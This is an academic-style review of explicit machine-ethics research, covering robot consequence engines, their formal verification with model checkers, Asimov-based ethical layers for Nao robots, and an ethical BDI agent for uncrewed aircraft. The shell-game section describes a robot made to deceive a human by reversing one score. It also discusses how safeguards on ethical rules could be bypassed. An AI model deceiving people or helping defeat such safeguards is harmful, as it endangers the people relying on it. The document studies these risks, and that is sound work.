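| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

A thus saved at least one proxy in 19 runs, or about 58%. In the other runs it saved neither, although it clearly had time to save one. The videos showed that it failed because it started towards one proxy, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost the time it needed to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. The two rescues had almost equal scores, so a small movement by any of the robots could change which one scored higher in the next cycle.

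The successes were largely due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same time or place, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and A was on its way before the engine detected the other. When the first rescue was quick, A occasionally had time for a second.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, attribute the dithering to A having no memory of what it decided half a second earlier. So the fresh start in each cycle, which corrected the engine's errors when there was one person to save, also made A indecisive when there were two. They considered having the robot stick to its first decision and called this "just as bad". They don't explain why, but presumably such a robot would keep heading for the first person even after that person had stopped. A compromise would be to let the robot change course only when the new option is better by a clear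 margin.

Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics and not on engineering. This is a good reason for engineers not to decide on their own whether a child comes before an adult, but a weaker reason for leaving out any rule at all. Without a rule, random variation determined which person the robot chose. If the robot had instead tossed a coin and committed to the result, it would have favoured neither person and would probably have saved someone in many of the 14 runs that ended with both in the hole.

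### A limited consequentialist

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield answers the title question with "not very". He relies on the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read the 2014 paper and concluded that the robot is consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions by their outcomes. She argued that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot can take one kind of moral consideration into account even if it can't choose the right action all things considered. Winfield adds that a simulator can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics rest on duties or virtues.

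The robot also considers only some consequences. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that simulating movement can predict injuries but does not help establish risks to a person's autonomy. They also doubt that simulation could capture how private information spreads within a family or among health workers. Even in the hole example, the robot would block a repair worker who meant to climb in. Winfield reports a partial remedy from later experiments, in which the robot calls out "danger!" If the proxy human replies that it has understood, the robot reclassifies the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it pass.

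Winfield calls the robot an "ethical zombie". In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he says it behaves ethically because its programmers made it do so, not because it chooses to. It also can't justify its decisions afterwards. For these reasons he considers it not a full ethical agent in Moor's sense but an explicit one, since it predicts consequences and applies an ethical rule to them.

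Even that classification is open to doubt. The e-puck dealt with only one type of hazard, whereas Moor had varied situations in mind, and when two rescues conflicted it often achieved neither. In 2014 Winfield and colleagues wrote only of a "minimally ethical robot", but in his 2025 talk Winfield called the experiment, to the best of his knowledge, the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot.

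He has been more consistent about the purpose of the work. In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he describes it as a scientific attempt to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour and what machinery that requires, but he remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world. Work on the humanoid successor had added to his doubts, because reversing the sign of a single value turned a protective robot into an aggressive one. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he concluded that the risk of someone hacking or misusing a driverless car's ethical rules might outweigh the benefits of having them. In 2025 he said that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and that he expected none for some years.

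## The consequence engine rewritten as declarative rules and model-checked

Nobody had proved that the e-pucks' weights always gave humans priority. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield replaced the weighted sum with a small declarative language and checked the result with the model checker AJPF. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher described the change as a move from metrics to logical reasoning about how severe an outcome is and whether a human or the robot suffers it.

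Dennis began coding on 24 September 2014, according to the Verifiable Autonomy project's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), an open notebook of daily logs. The prototype took less than a week, and the group presented it at a workshop in Austin in January 2015.

### Two rules and a recursive filter

A program in this language contains two declarations. One lists the types of actor in order of priority, and the other gives each outcome a severity. With the numbers from the hole example, they amount to:

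```
Priority:  human, then robot
Severity:  safe = 0, collision = 4, hole = 10
```

The engine then applies two operational rules whenever the robot has to choose.

1. *Model the applicable actions.* The engine passes each option to a simulator, which returns a list of outcomes. Each outcome pairs an actor with an event, such as ⟨human, hole⟩ for a person who falls in. The engine stores the list with the option.
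2. *Evaluate the outcomes.* The engine takes the full set of options and filters it once for each type of actor, in order of priority.

For the second rule, let harm(*a*, *h*) be the sum of the severities of all outcomes that option *a* has for actors of type *h*. A function called best keeps the options with the lowest sum:

best(*h*, *S*) = { *a* ∈ *S* : harm(*a*, *h*) ≤ harm(*a*′, *h*) for every *a*′ ∈ *S* }

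The filter works through the priority list recursively. Here [] is the empty list, and *h* :: *T* is a list with *h* at the front and *T* as the rest:

filter([], *S*) = *S*

filter(*h* :: *T*, *S*) = filter(*T*, best(*h*, *S*))

This produces a strict priority order, in which the robot's own safety counts only when choosing among options that are equally good for humans. The filter also always returns at least one option if it is given any, because some option always has the lowest sum.

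Suppose two people are walking towards a hole and the robot can save at most one of them. It has four options:

| Option | Outcomes for the two people | Human sum | Outcome for the robot | Robot sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁: stand still | Both fall | 20 | Safe | 0 |
| *a*₂: drive into one person's path | One falls, one collides with the robot | 14 | Collision | 4 |
| *a*₃: warn one person from the edge of the hole | One falls, one stops safely | 10 | Falls in | 10 |
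| *a*₄: warn one person from beside a railing | One falls, one stops safely | 10 | Hits the railing | 4 |

The filter first compares the sums for humans, where the lowest is 10, and keeps *a*₃ and *a*₄. It then compares those two actions' sums for the robot and returns *a*₄, whose sum of 4 is lower than *a*₃'s 10. Winfield's original if-then rule would have returned both. If a programmer put the robot first in the priority list, the filter would keep only *a*₁ and both people would fall.

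The first version of the engine would also have chosen *a*₁. Until 1 October 2014, it scored each option by the worst outcome for each type of actor. All four options include a fall, so all four would have scored 10 for humans, and the choice would have depended on the robot's own safety. The Verifiable Autonomy project recorded that day that Dennis had switched to adding up the outcomes, so that a robot unable to save both people would at least save one.

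Adding up severities trades one person's safety against another's. With these severities, three collisions add up to 12 and one fall to 10, so the robot would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. The designers therefore still have to choose the numbers carefully, even though the priority of human safety over the robot's no longer depends on them.

The language ranks types of actor, and Dennis, Fisher and Winfield put both people in the same type. A designer could make each person a separate type and rank a child above an adult. Without such a ranking, the filter can return two rescues that it ranks equally. In the test system, a separate step then chose the option that brought the robot closest to its goal, so whom the robot saved would depend on where it was trying to go.

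### The 5 by 5 grid

AJPF needed a finite number of states, so the arena became a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot and two simulated humans, H1 and H2, started in a column along one side, and the robot's goal was on the far side, behind the hole. At each step the robot could travel in a straight line to any square, while each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Only a collision with the robot stopped the humans, so every rescue required a collision, a trade-off the e-pucks never faced.

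To predict an option's outcomes, the simulator worked out every square the robot would cross. The robot would fall if its path included the hole, and any human on the path would collide with it, which counted as a collision for both. The simulator also predicted a fall for any human standing next to the hole, although that human had an even chance of staying put.

AJPF confirmed that the robot always reached its goal, but not that the humans never fell, because H2 fell in some runs. At the first step nobody was in danger, so every safe option passed the filter and the robot chose among them by distance to the goal. The hole blocked the direct route, and the closest the robot could safely get to the goal was a far corner. If H2 meanwhile stepped up to the hole, the hole lay between them, so the robot could not reach H2 in a straight line without falling in first. H2 then fell at its next move.

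Dennis, Fisher and Winfield then checked a weaker property. They had the environment tell the robot when a human was in danger and when a safe path to that human existed. This information did not affect the robot's choices, but AJPF could refer to it. In her slides, Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, paraphrases the result: if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger, the human does not fall. (The formula printed in the 2015 paper has its brackets in a different place. Read strictly, it covers only runs in which the human is in danger from the very first moment, and there are none.)

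The property held for both humans, but the robot never had to abandon one person it could reach to save another. Whenever both were in danger, the hole in the grid cut the robot off from H2, and the property did not apply to H2 because it requires a safe path. The proof therefore gives no evidence about how the robot would choose between two people it could reach.

### How often human 2 falls

AJPF can find out whether a fall is possible but not how likely it is. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield therefore exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The Verifiable Autonomy project's notebook contains the output for both versions of the engine:

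| Question put to PRISM | Worst outcome counts (30 September) | Outcomes added up (6 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot reach its goal? | 1 | 1 |
| Does H1 fall? | 0.125 | 0 |
| Do both humans fall? | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Does H2 stay out of the hole throughout? | 0.71875 | 0.71875 |

H2 falls with probability 0.28125, not 0.71875 as the published paper states. The query in the notebook was `P=? [G (!brobothuman2hole)]`, where `!` means "not". According to *The P operator*, a page of PRISM's manual, G means that a property remains true in every state of a run. So 0.71875 is the probability that H2 never falls.

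The other figures support this reading. Each human must move twice to fall, and the robot can reach its goal in two steps. Both humans step up to the hole during the first step with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Under the older engine, the robot then went on to the goal. H1 therefore fell with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125, and both fell with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625, as PRISM calculated. By the same calculation, H2 falls within two steps with probability 1/4. The remaining 0.03 presumably comes from longer runs, in which the robot stops to help H1, giving H2 more time to move.

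The paper's explanation of why only H2 falls is still correct. The robot always went to the same far corner, so the hole always separated it from the same person. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield note that the result would have differed if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares.

None of these probabilities apply to the e-pucks. The proxy humans in those experiments drove steadily towards the hole, whereas the simulated humans stood still half the time, so many runs ended before either human was in danger. The simulated robot could also cross the grid in one step, so it had no time to switch back and forth between two rescues. PRISM's figures are exact only for this model, in which the designers set the humans' chance of moving at 50%.

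### The engine on its own

The grid covers a single scenario, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield removed it and verified the engine alone to get a more general result. The engine had no beliefs that AJPF could inspect, so they extended the language to store the predicted outcomes and the selected options as beliefs.

A special environment supplied the engine with four abstract options, *a*₁ to *a*₄, without describing the robot's actions. Each option could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides, the robot collides. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations for one option and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and AJPF explored every one. Some are physically odd, such as a collision that affects the robot alone, but including them makes the result independent of any particular simulator.

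The first theorem is about harm to the human:

□ (B selected(*a*₁) ∧ B human_falls(*a*₁) → B human_falls(*a*₂) ∧ B human_falls(*a*₃) ∧ B human_falls(*a*₄))

In words, if the engine selects an option in which it predicts that the human will fall, it predicts the same for every other option. By the second theorem, if the engine selects an option in which the robot falls, then in every other option the human falls, the human collides or the robot falls. So the engine sacrifices the robot only when no other option would spare the robot without harming the human. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield report similar theorems for the remaining outcomes.

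The first theorem also follows from the definition of the filter. A selected option has the lowest human sum, so if it includes a fall, every other option must also have a sum of at least 10. A collision alone gives only 4, so every other option must include a fall. This argument works for any number of options if a fall is more severe than a collision. Model checking also verifies that the Java program follows the definition, since a programming error could break the priority order even when the mathematics is right.

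That assurance takes a long time to obtain. According to the Verifiable Autonomy project, AJPF took almost two hours to check a single property. A fifth option would multiply the combinations by 16, to more than a million, and the e-pucks' thirty options would produce far too many to check.

The theorems also do not fully determine the engine's behaviour. Each option had at most one fall and one collision for "the human", so the engine never had to compare one casualty with two. The first version, which ignored the number of casualties, would also have satisfied both theorems. In the grid study, however, H1 fell in 12.5% of runs with the old version and in none with the new one. Dennis's slides list both kinds of check. One establishes that the program always picks the least bad option according to its theory, and the other, which Dennis calls scenario probing, examines whether it makes the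 right choice in specific cases.

A University of Liverpool post from 2014, written when the workshop accepted the paper, calls the work "only preliminary" and the proof's scenario "very abstract". But in 2024, Dennis and Fisher described the same method being used to verify a later robot's governor, with the governor alone in an environment that supplies every combination of predictions.

The code is also still available in the MCAPL Project's repository, under the name "A Declarative Ethical Governor". Dennis (2024) confirms in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* that the code comes with the framework, but does not document it. The framework runs only on Java 8. Researchers still discuss the engine as earlier work on verified machine ethics, for example in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025).

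### Limits of the language

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield point out that the order of priority is too rigid. A designer may want to let the robot move uncomfortably close to someone if it would otherwise be destroyed, but the language cannot express this exception. A list that ranked pairs of actor and outcome could express it by placing "robot destroyed" above "human crowded" and below "human injured".

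The language also cannot represent context, so each outcome is equally bad in all circumstances. This is a serious limit for a home robot, which may have to choose between respecting a person's privacy and reporting a problem. The right choice can depend on who would receive the information and how urgent the problem is, but a single severity for "privacy lost" cannot reflect either.

The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it cannot reject a harmless option that leads only to bad ones. In the grid study, for example, moving to the far corner harms nobody but can leave H2 out of reach one step later. Dennis noticed this on 30 September and suggested in the notebook that the group might change the scenario to avoid it, which would have improved the figures without removing the weakness. Simulating two moves ahead could reveal the danger, but with 25 possible destinations per step,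 the robot would have to compare up to 25² = 625 sequences.

The engine also depends on its simulator, and the theorems do not cover the simulator's errors. The engine cannot derive its own priorities from first principles, so people have to set them beforehand.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wanted to try the engine on physical robots next by connecting it to the Robot Operating System, widely used software for robot control. They hoped to learn how proofs and experiments could complement each other. They also expected the language to need more BDI features, since they had already had to give the engine beliefs before AJPF could check it.

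## An ethical layer that scores simulated outcomes by Asimov's laws

While Dennis and her colleagues rewrote the e-pucks' weights as declarative rules, Winfield's laboratory kept numerical scores and moved to humanoid robots. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) presented the Ethical Layer, a governor that simulates a robot's options and scores the outcomes by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) presented a revised design that draws on a theory of human thought.

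### Four modules and a feedback loop

The Ethical Layer can check goals, tasks or actions before the robot executes them. The 2016 design has four modules:

- *Generation* adds options to those the controller proposes. A factory robot, for example, should always consider stopping a person who walks towards a dangerous machine, even if its controller never suggests this.
- *Prediction* works out what each option would lead to.
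- *Evaluation* compares the outcomes with the ethical rules. It gives each option a number or a simple yes or no, and it can force or forbid an option.
- *Interpretation* turns the result into a reason that an untrained user can follow, for instance that the robot stopped her at a door because the room behind it is dangerous.

If no option is good enough, the evaluation module sends feedback on what went wrong to the generation module, which then produces more options. For example, if the simulation predicts that opening a door would hit someone behind it, the generation module can add a warning before the door opens. Vanderelst and Winfield expect this feedback loop to matter most for robots that can move in many ways, because no list could cover all their options beforehand.

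The experiments tested neither the loop nor the interpretation module. The robot built its list of up to five options by a fixed procedure. The 2017 version drops the generation module, which was meant to cover cases the controller misses, and assumes that the controller supplies the options, including any rescue. Vanderelst and Winfield cite evidence that people weigh only two or three strategies at a time, and infer that a robot should also need only a few. But evidence about how people choose does not ensure that a robot's few options will include a rescue.

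### Prediction by association or by simulation

The prediction module can work by association or by simulation. In association, the robot looks up the outcome in a stored record of actions and results, which a programmer writes or a learning algorithm fills in. For example, the record might contain what happens when the robot delivers a package to a certain room. In simulation, the robot runs an internal model, as the e-pucks did.

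Predicting outcomes by association takes less computing than simulating them, but simulation can give a correct prediction in a situation that nobody has recorded. Designers therefore do not have to list every hazard in advance, although the simulation's model must still include the hazard, as it had to include the hole in the e-puck experiments.

Both methods can be coarse or detailed. The experiments used a coarse simulation in which every agent moves in a straight line and stops when it comes within half a metre of another robot. The layer predicted the human's destination by picking the one whose direction most closely matched the human's gaze.

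Vanderelst and Winfield want robots to infer people's goals because this gives earlier warning of danger. If a robot can tell that a woman hurrying down a corridor is taking a package to a dangerous room, it can stop her well before she opens the door. They admit that a general model of human behaviour would be very hard to build, but think that a model for one setting, such as a factory hall, might be enough.

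The 2017 version connects the ethical layer to the simulation theory of cognition, which holds that people think by running the processes they use for perceiving and acting, without moving. The theory motivates the design but provides few details, because cognitive science has not yet explained how mental simulation works. Vanderelst and Winfield describe their simulation module as ad hoc. They present their method as an addition to logic-based machine ethics.

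### Five reasons for a separate layer

In living creatures, ethical decisions probably use the same machinery as other decisions. Vanderelst and Winfield accept this but give five engineering reasons for a separate layer:

1. *Standardisation.* One design can serve many robots and controllers.
2. *Fail-safe.* The layer checks behaviour just before the robot executes it.
3. *Verifiability.* Engineers can examine the layer apart from the controller, perhaps with formal proofs.
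4. *Adaptability.* Designers can switch between different ethics for different settings or users.
5. *Accountability.* The layer holds all the data behind an intervention, so it can justify the choice to people or produce a report after a failure.

The fail-safe argument is weaker here than for Arkin's governor, because this layer can force actions as well as veto them. Adaptability also has a drawback, which Vanderelst and Winfield themselves pointed out two years later.

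### How the score ranks the laws

Asimov's First Law covers harm to humans. The Second requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the First or Second.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, summarises the implementation as a set of penalties, largest for breaking the First Law and smallest for the Third. The formula in the 2016 preprint is less orderly. For each option, the layer predicts where the human and the robot will end up and gives each of them a safety score

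*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

where *d* is the distance in metres from the dangerous place. This S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, gives about 0.08 at the dangerous place itself, 0.5 at 25 cm, 0.92 at half a metre and more than 0.999 at one metre. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the curve's two parameters arbitrarily and report that other values give similar results. The layer then combines the scores:

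total = *q*(human) + *q*(robot), if there is no order and *q*(human) > 0.75

total = *q*(human), in all other cases

If the best total exceeds the worst by more than 0.2, the layer sends the robot to the best option. Otherwise, it does not interfere with the controller.

The threshold of 0.75 corresponds to about 36 cm from the danger. When there is no order, every option that keeps the human beyond that distance scores more than 0.75, and every other option scores at most 0.75. The robot's own safety cannot reverse this ranking, so the First Law outranks the Third.

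Beyond 36 cm, however, a gain in one score offsets an equal loss in the other. Suppose one option leaves the human 40 cm from the danger and the robot far away, while another leaves the human a metre away and the robot at 25 cm. The totals are about 1.82 and 1.50, so the robot chooses the first option, which protects itself but leaves the human closer to the danger. The declarative filter of Dennis, Fisher and Winfield would choose the second if it ranked outcomes by the same scores.

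The score reflects the Second Law only indirectly. An order removes the robot's own safety from the total, but obeying the order adds nothing. When the human is safe, all options therefore tie and the layer does not intervene. The robot obeys because the order has already replaced its goal. If a fault in the controller dropped the order, the layer would not restore it. The 2017 version fixes this with an extra term that applies only while the human is safe, adding +1 for an option that carries out the order and −1 for one that disregards it.

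The revised version also enforces the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Vanderelst and Winfield added this margin so that noise would not make the robot switch back and forth. Read literally, the rule would prevent a rescue whenever the two best places to intercept the human scored less than 0.2 apart. The robots did intervene in the experiments, so the program may compare the scores differently.

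### Four experiments with humanoid robots

The experiments used two Naos, the 60 cm humanoids that the Andersons also worked with. One ran the Ethical Layer and the other acted as the proxy human. They walked in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two small tables, A and B, as destinations. The programmers designated one table as dangerous. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, and the layer made a new decision about once a second.

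The robot could go to either of the two tables or, if the proxy was walking, to one of three points along the proxy's predicted path. (The preprint counts a proxy slower than 0.05 metres per second as standing still, although the proxy's top speed was about 0.03. The journal version has 0.005, which makes sense.) The proxy gave orders by saying which table the robot should go to, and the robot interpreted them using speech recognition.

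The table gives the design and result of each experiment. The totals follow from the 2016 formula if every safe position is at least a metre from the danger.

| Experiment | Situation | Approximate totals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Robot heads for dangerous B, proxy stands still, no order | A: 2.0, B: 1.1 | Robot goes to A |
| 2. Obedience | Same, but the proxy orders the robot to B | A: 1.0, B: 1.0 | Robot goes to B |
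| 3. Human safety | Proxy walks to dangerous A, robot heads for B, no order | Intercept: 2.0, B: 0.1 | Robot blocks the proxy, then goes to B |
| 4. Safety against obedience | Same, but the proxy orders the robot to B | Intercept: 1.0, B: 0.1 | Robot blocks the proxy, then obeys |

The experiments cover the Third Law alone and each of the three priorities between laws. In a variant of the fourth experiment, A was safe and B was dangerous. The robot walked straight to B as ordered, so it disobeyed only when the proxy needed help. Vanderelst and Winfield ran the same program throughout and changed only the destinations, the danger and the orders.

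In the five plotted runs of each experiment, the robot behaved as the laws require. This is good evidence that the program implements the intended order of the laws in these situations, but weaker evidence about how it would work with people. The proxy for a person walked less than half as fast as the robot, always stopped when blocked, and counted as safe from then on. A real person might walk on as soon as the robot had left.

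### The slower person first

The preprint also reports a test, omitted from the journal version, with two proxies. One walked towards A and the other towards B, both of which were dangerous. The layer added the two human scores. Vanderelst and Winfield had expected that a sensible robot would stop the person closest to danger and then try to reach the other. Instead, the robot went to the slower walker every time. In ten further runs with both walkers set to the same speed, chance variations in speed decided which one it tried to save.

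The robot chooses the slow walker because that person is still far from the danger when the robot arrives. The formula scores this slightly higher than stopping a fast walker close to the danger. The layer compares single actions, so it cannot take into account that the robot could stop the slow walker later.

Adding up the scores may have caused another problem. If one person is safe and the other reaches the danger, the sum is about 1.08, which is above the old threshold of 0.75. A program that still used that threshold would treat the humans as safe and start to count the robot's own safety.

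Vanderelst and Winfield did not foresee the result and concede that people could regard it as unethical. They conclude that ethical software needs formal verification. But a model checker can only check a property that someone has specified, in this case that the person with less time takes priority. Here, a simple experiment revealed the problem before anyone had thought of that property.

### The dispute over Asimov's laws

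Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson rejected Asimov's laws as a guide for robots because the laws can conflict. They proposed four duties for medical settings: respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm, promote welfare and distribute resources justly. The ranking of these duties changes from case to case. In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield reply that reordering Asimov's laws case by case would resolve their conflicts just as well, and that the Andersons' duties cover a narrower field.

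The reply is partly convincing, because Asimov's laws already include an order of priority. But that order doesn't settle conflicts within a single law, such as the one in the test with two proxies. The First Law forbids the robot to let either person come to harm, but doesn't specify what the robot should do when it can reach only one.

Other objections concern the words in the laws. A robot would have to recognise harm, including distress and injuries that appear years later, and understand whatever people order it to do. The experiments avoid both difficulties by defining harm as a distance from a table and limiting orders to two possible sentences.

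According to Nallur, researchers generally accept that Asimov's laws are unsuitable for implementation. Vanderelst and Winfield do not claim otherwise. They chose the laws because the laws were written for robots, unlike utilitarianism. They expect real applications to need specialised rules. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher described the laws as a "test code of ethics" for a later robot that used a BDI agent as its judge. They did not claim to have shown that the order of the laws matches the values of the people affected.

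Asimov's laws are useful for testing the ethical layer because they give a definite answer in each of the four experiments, so anyone can see whether the robot got it right. A failed experiment would be hard to interpret if it used a code that experts dispute.

Vanderelst and Winfield say the layer is practical only if designers can express the rules in terms of outcomes and the robot can predict those outcomes. Their example is the Andersons' robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. It accepts a refusal if the expected harm and the lost benefit are both below a limit. A health worker or a database can supply the figures. In that case the layer no longer simulates anything, and the patient's autonomy, which is the reason for accepting a refusal, affects the decision only through the choice of limit.

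### The shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under a cup, shuffles the cups and takes bets on where it is. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, imagine a player with a robot assistant, Walter, who can see through the cups. They staged a version with two Nao robots and two large buttons on the floor. One Nao acted as the assistant and knew which button was correct. The other stood in for the human and started walking towards one of the buttons without knowing whether it was the right one.

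The robot had five options: do nothing, go to the left button, go to the right button, point to the left one or point to the right one. Its simulation assumed that the human would follow any pointing. The layer scored the outcomes for human and robot with the same sigmoid as before, with slope 10 and offset 0.25, where *d* was now the final distance from the wrong button. One line of the program then determined which score counted:

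| Version | Score | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*(human) | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct button, human switches |
| Competitive | *q*(robot) | Robot takes the correct button and blocks the human | Robot takes the correct button, human continues to the wrong one |
| Aggressive | −*q*(human) | Robot points to the wrong button, human switches | Robot does nothing |

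Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each of the six cases. The rest of the program, including the predictions, stayed the same. The aggressive robot misleads the human with the same knowledge that the ethical robot uses to help, namely that people go where the robot points.

The competitive robot's score rewards distance from the wrong button rather than arrival at the correct one. A robot standing a metre from the wrong button already scores more than 0.999, so walking to the correct button adds less than 0.001. The robot still walks there because the layer chooses the highest-scoring option, however small its lead, once the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2.

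### From one line of code to the need for law

Vanderelst and Winfield concluded in 2016 that engineering cannot prevent the misuse of ethical robots and that society needs regulation backed by legislation. Their experiment supports only a more general point, that a program built to choose the option with the highest score will choose the one with the lowest if someone reverses the sign of the scores. A chess program, for example, would try to lose. In the 2018 conference version, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, they call their result "hardly surprising" and accept that robots without explicit ethics need governance just as much.

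They also describe three risks of ethical robots: a manufacturer could hide exploitative behaviour in a product, as Volkswagen hid its diesel emissions; a user or engineer could choose bad settings; and hackers could alter the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. The second risk is hard to reconcile with the preprint's praise for layers that adapt to each user. They worry most about hacking. They argue that explicit ethics makes robots "uniquely vulnerable" because it concentrates their behaviour in a few rules.

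The argument is plausible if it is only about convenience, because a small, separate and readable set of rules is easy to find and reverse for the same reason that it is easy to verify. Nallur points out that a typing error could reverse the robot's priorities without any attacker. But Vanderelst and Winfield did not compare their robot with one that lacked an ethical layer. An ordinary driverless car also predicts where pedestrians will walk and assigns a penalty to hitting them, and reversing that penalty would be just as deadly. The danger seems to come from the ability to predict what will hurt people and act on that prediction, whether or not the designers call the program ethical.

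Technical safeguards offer only partial protection. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), Winfield suggested requiring a robot to obtain a cryptographic ticket from a secure server before it uses its ethical functions. Under the 2018 proposal, a robot that fails this check continues without explicit ethics, so an attacker could remove the protection by blocking the connection. The preprint proposes disabling the robot instead, which is safer for a robot on a factory floor than for one on a motorway. Neither scheme protects the information the rules use. If someone told the ethical robot in the shell game that the wrong button was the correct one, it would mislead the human without any change to its code.

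The argument for legislation is strongest for manufacturers who deliberately write a harmful score, because they would also control the safeguards. But that argument applies to all kinds of robots and does not depend on the shell game. Vanderelst and Winfield note that product liability and the laws of war already cover some robots, but they do not specify what new legislation should require.

Their later doubts about ethical decision-making in safety-critical robots need a different kind of support, a comparison of the harm that corrupted robots might do with the harm that working ones would prevent. Neither version of the paper estimates either harm. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues find good initial reasons to pursue the field and treat its risks as something to manage. Winfield himself wrote in August 2016 that the benefits far outweighed the risks,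 and his 2018 doubts rested on the same three experiments.

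## A BDI agent that picks the least unethical plan

Aviation already has some of the oversight that Vanderelst and Winfield want for ethical robots, since authorities certify an aircraft before it may fly. Human pilots normally follow the Rules of the Air, the traffic law of aviation, but will break them to save a life. Autonomous aircraft pose an extra problem because regulators cannot expect a program to make this exception, as they can with a pilot. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proposed a BDI agent for an uncrewed aircraft that breaks a rule only when it has no better plan. They wrote it in Ethan, a language that extends Gwendolen, and published the full version in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016).

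In normal operation, the agent uses plans that programmers wrote beforehand and checked against the Rules of the Air. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical by default. A situation counts as unforeseen when no plan applies, or when the agent has tried its plans without success. The agent then requests new ones from a separate planner. Each new plan comes annotated with the ethical principles it might violate, and the agent picks the least unethical plan.

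Ethan's principles are soft constraints, which the agent may violate if it has no better choice, because an aircraft that is running out of fuel has to land somewhere. Arkin's governor, by contrast, can reject every proposal, because a robot can always hold its fire.

### Principles, contexts and policies

In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher repeat the formal definitions from the 2016 version. An ethical principle, written E*φ*, says that the agent considers it unethical to cause ¬*φ* or allow it to happen, where *φ* is a logical statement such as "nobody is harmed". An ethical policy is a finite set of principles and an order that ranks them by how unethical it is to violate each one. Any two principles can be compared, but they can share a rank.

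A general principle like "do not harm people" does not tell the agent which movements would break it. Moving ten metres to the left can endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground and be harmless when it is in the air. Dennis and colleagues therefore translate each general principle into concrete ones for each context. In their prototype, a context is a phase of flight, such as taxiing, take-off or landing, and the aircraft is always in exactly one. A concrete principle has the form

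E(*c*, *φ*, *i*)

where *c* is the context, *φ* is the concrete principle and *i* is its rank. Ranks start at 1, and a higher number means a more serious violation.

### Comparing two plans

Let *n*ᵣ(*p*) be the number of principles of rank *r* that plan *p* violates. To compare plans *p* and *q*, the agent looks for the highest rank at which the two numbers differ:

*p* is more ethical than *q* ⇔ *n*ᵣ(*p*) < *n*ᵣ(*q*) at the highest rank *r* where *n*ᵣ(*p*) ≠ *n*ᵣ(*q*)

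A plan without violations is better than any plan with violations. If two plans have the same number of violations at every rank, they are equally ethical. The 2013 paper does not specify which of two tied plans the agent executes.

This formula restates a two-clause definition that contains an error and an ambiguity. The first clause is meant to prefer plan *p* to plan *q* if *q* violates a principle more serious than any that *p* violates, but as printed it compares one plan with itself. The second clause covers plans that violate equally serious principles. It requires "exactly one" matching violation at each higher rank, which makes sense only if each violation by one plan is paired with a different violation by the other.

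The rule for ties can change which plan the agent chooses. Suppose one plan violates principles of ranks 4 and 3, and another violates principles of ranks 4, 2 and 1. The plans are equal at rank 4, and the second is better at rank 3, so the agent chooses the second. Dennis and Slavkovik later summarised the rule more loosely, saying that when two plans violate principles of the same priority, the agent prefers the one with fewer violations. Taken literally, that would favour the first plan.

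Every principle continues to apply while the agent compares plans. Dennis and colleagues contrast this with contrary-to-duty obligations in deontic logic, which arise only after someone has violated a more important duty.

### Landing with too little fuel

Dennis and colleagues developed three scenarios in discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the aircraft receives a warning that its fuel is low and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner returns three plans. The table marks the principles that each plan might violate, with their ranks:

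| Plan | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | 500-foot rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | | × | × | × | × |
| Field with people | × | | | × | |
| Empty public road | | × | | × | |

The 500-foot rule limits low flying. All three plans violate it, so it does not affect the choice.

At rank 5, landing in the field with people is worse than the other two plans. Landing in the field with power lines and landing on the road are equal at rank 4, but at rank 3 only the field with power lines endangers objects on the ground, so the agent lands on the road.

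Most of the ranking does not affect the choice here. The field with power lines violates every principle that the road violates and two more, so the agent would choose the road over it under any ranking. The agent only needs to rank people above infrastructure, which few would dispute. The scenario shows how the rule works, but it is not a hard moral case.

### The choice inside the reasoning cycle

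Ethan extends Gwendolen's reasoning cycle with a record of the plans the agent has tried, a call to the planner and the ethical comparison.

1. The agent perceives and updates its beliefs.
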